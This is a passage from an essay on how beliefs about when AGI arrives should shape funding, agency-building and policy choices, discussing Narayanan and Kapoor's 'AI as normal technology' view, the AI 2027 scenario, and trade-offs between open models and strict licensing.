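A funder might have to choose between training doctoral students who will be ready in five years and paying experienced engineers to test models now. If AGI arrives in three years, the students will be too late to help make it safe, but if it takes twenty, they may do much more good than another round of tests on models that will soon be obsolete. Likewise, a new government agency that takes four years to set up is useful only if AGI is more than four years away.

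The events of 2026 support the prediction that AI would improve rapidly, but they also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies and governments would be slow to put it in charge of real work. A few more years of slow adoption wouldn't settle the argument, because in the *AI 2027* scenario AI first transforms AI research, inside companies that already use it heavily, and the rest of the economy could look normal until quite late. Measuring whether AI shortens the time a laboratory needs to produce a much stronger model would give better evidence. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* also reports that Narayanan would change his mind significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test is helpful, but people could disagree about what counts as working.

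oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the idea of a normal technology is popular because people want it to be true. That may explain why people share the essay, but it isn't evidence about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made a fairer point when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new readers in 2025. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people whose views change with one product can't have had much evidence to begin with. That applies to people who panic after an impressive release too.

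Some disagreements don't depend on when AGI arrives. Te Hiku Media would have the same reason to refuse an American company's offer whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2058, and left futurists would want public ownership in either case. If someone thinks it is wrong for governments to restrict research because of dangers that reasonable people doubt, they will object to a ban even if AGI seems close.

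Others would become much easier if people could correct their mistakes later. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay advises governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI starts to look less normal. But by then the models will be on thousands of computers. Strict licensing can be hard to reverse too, because the few companies with licenses may become powerful enough to keep the rules that protect them.
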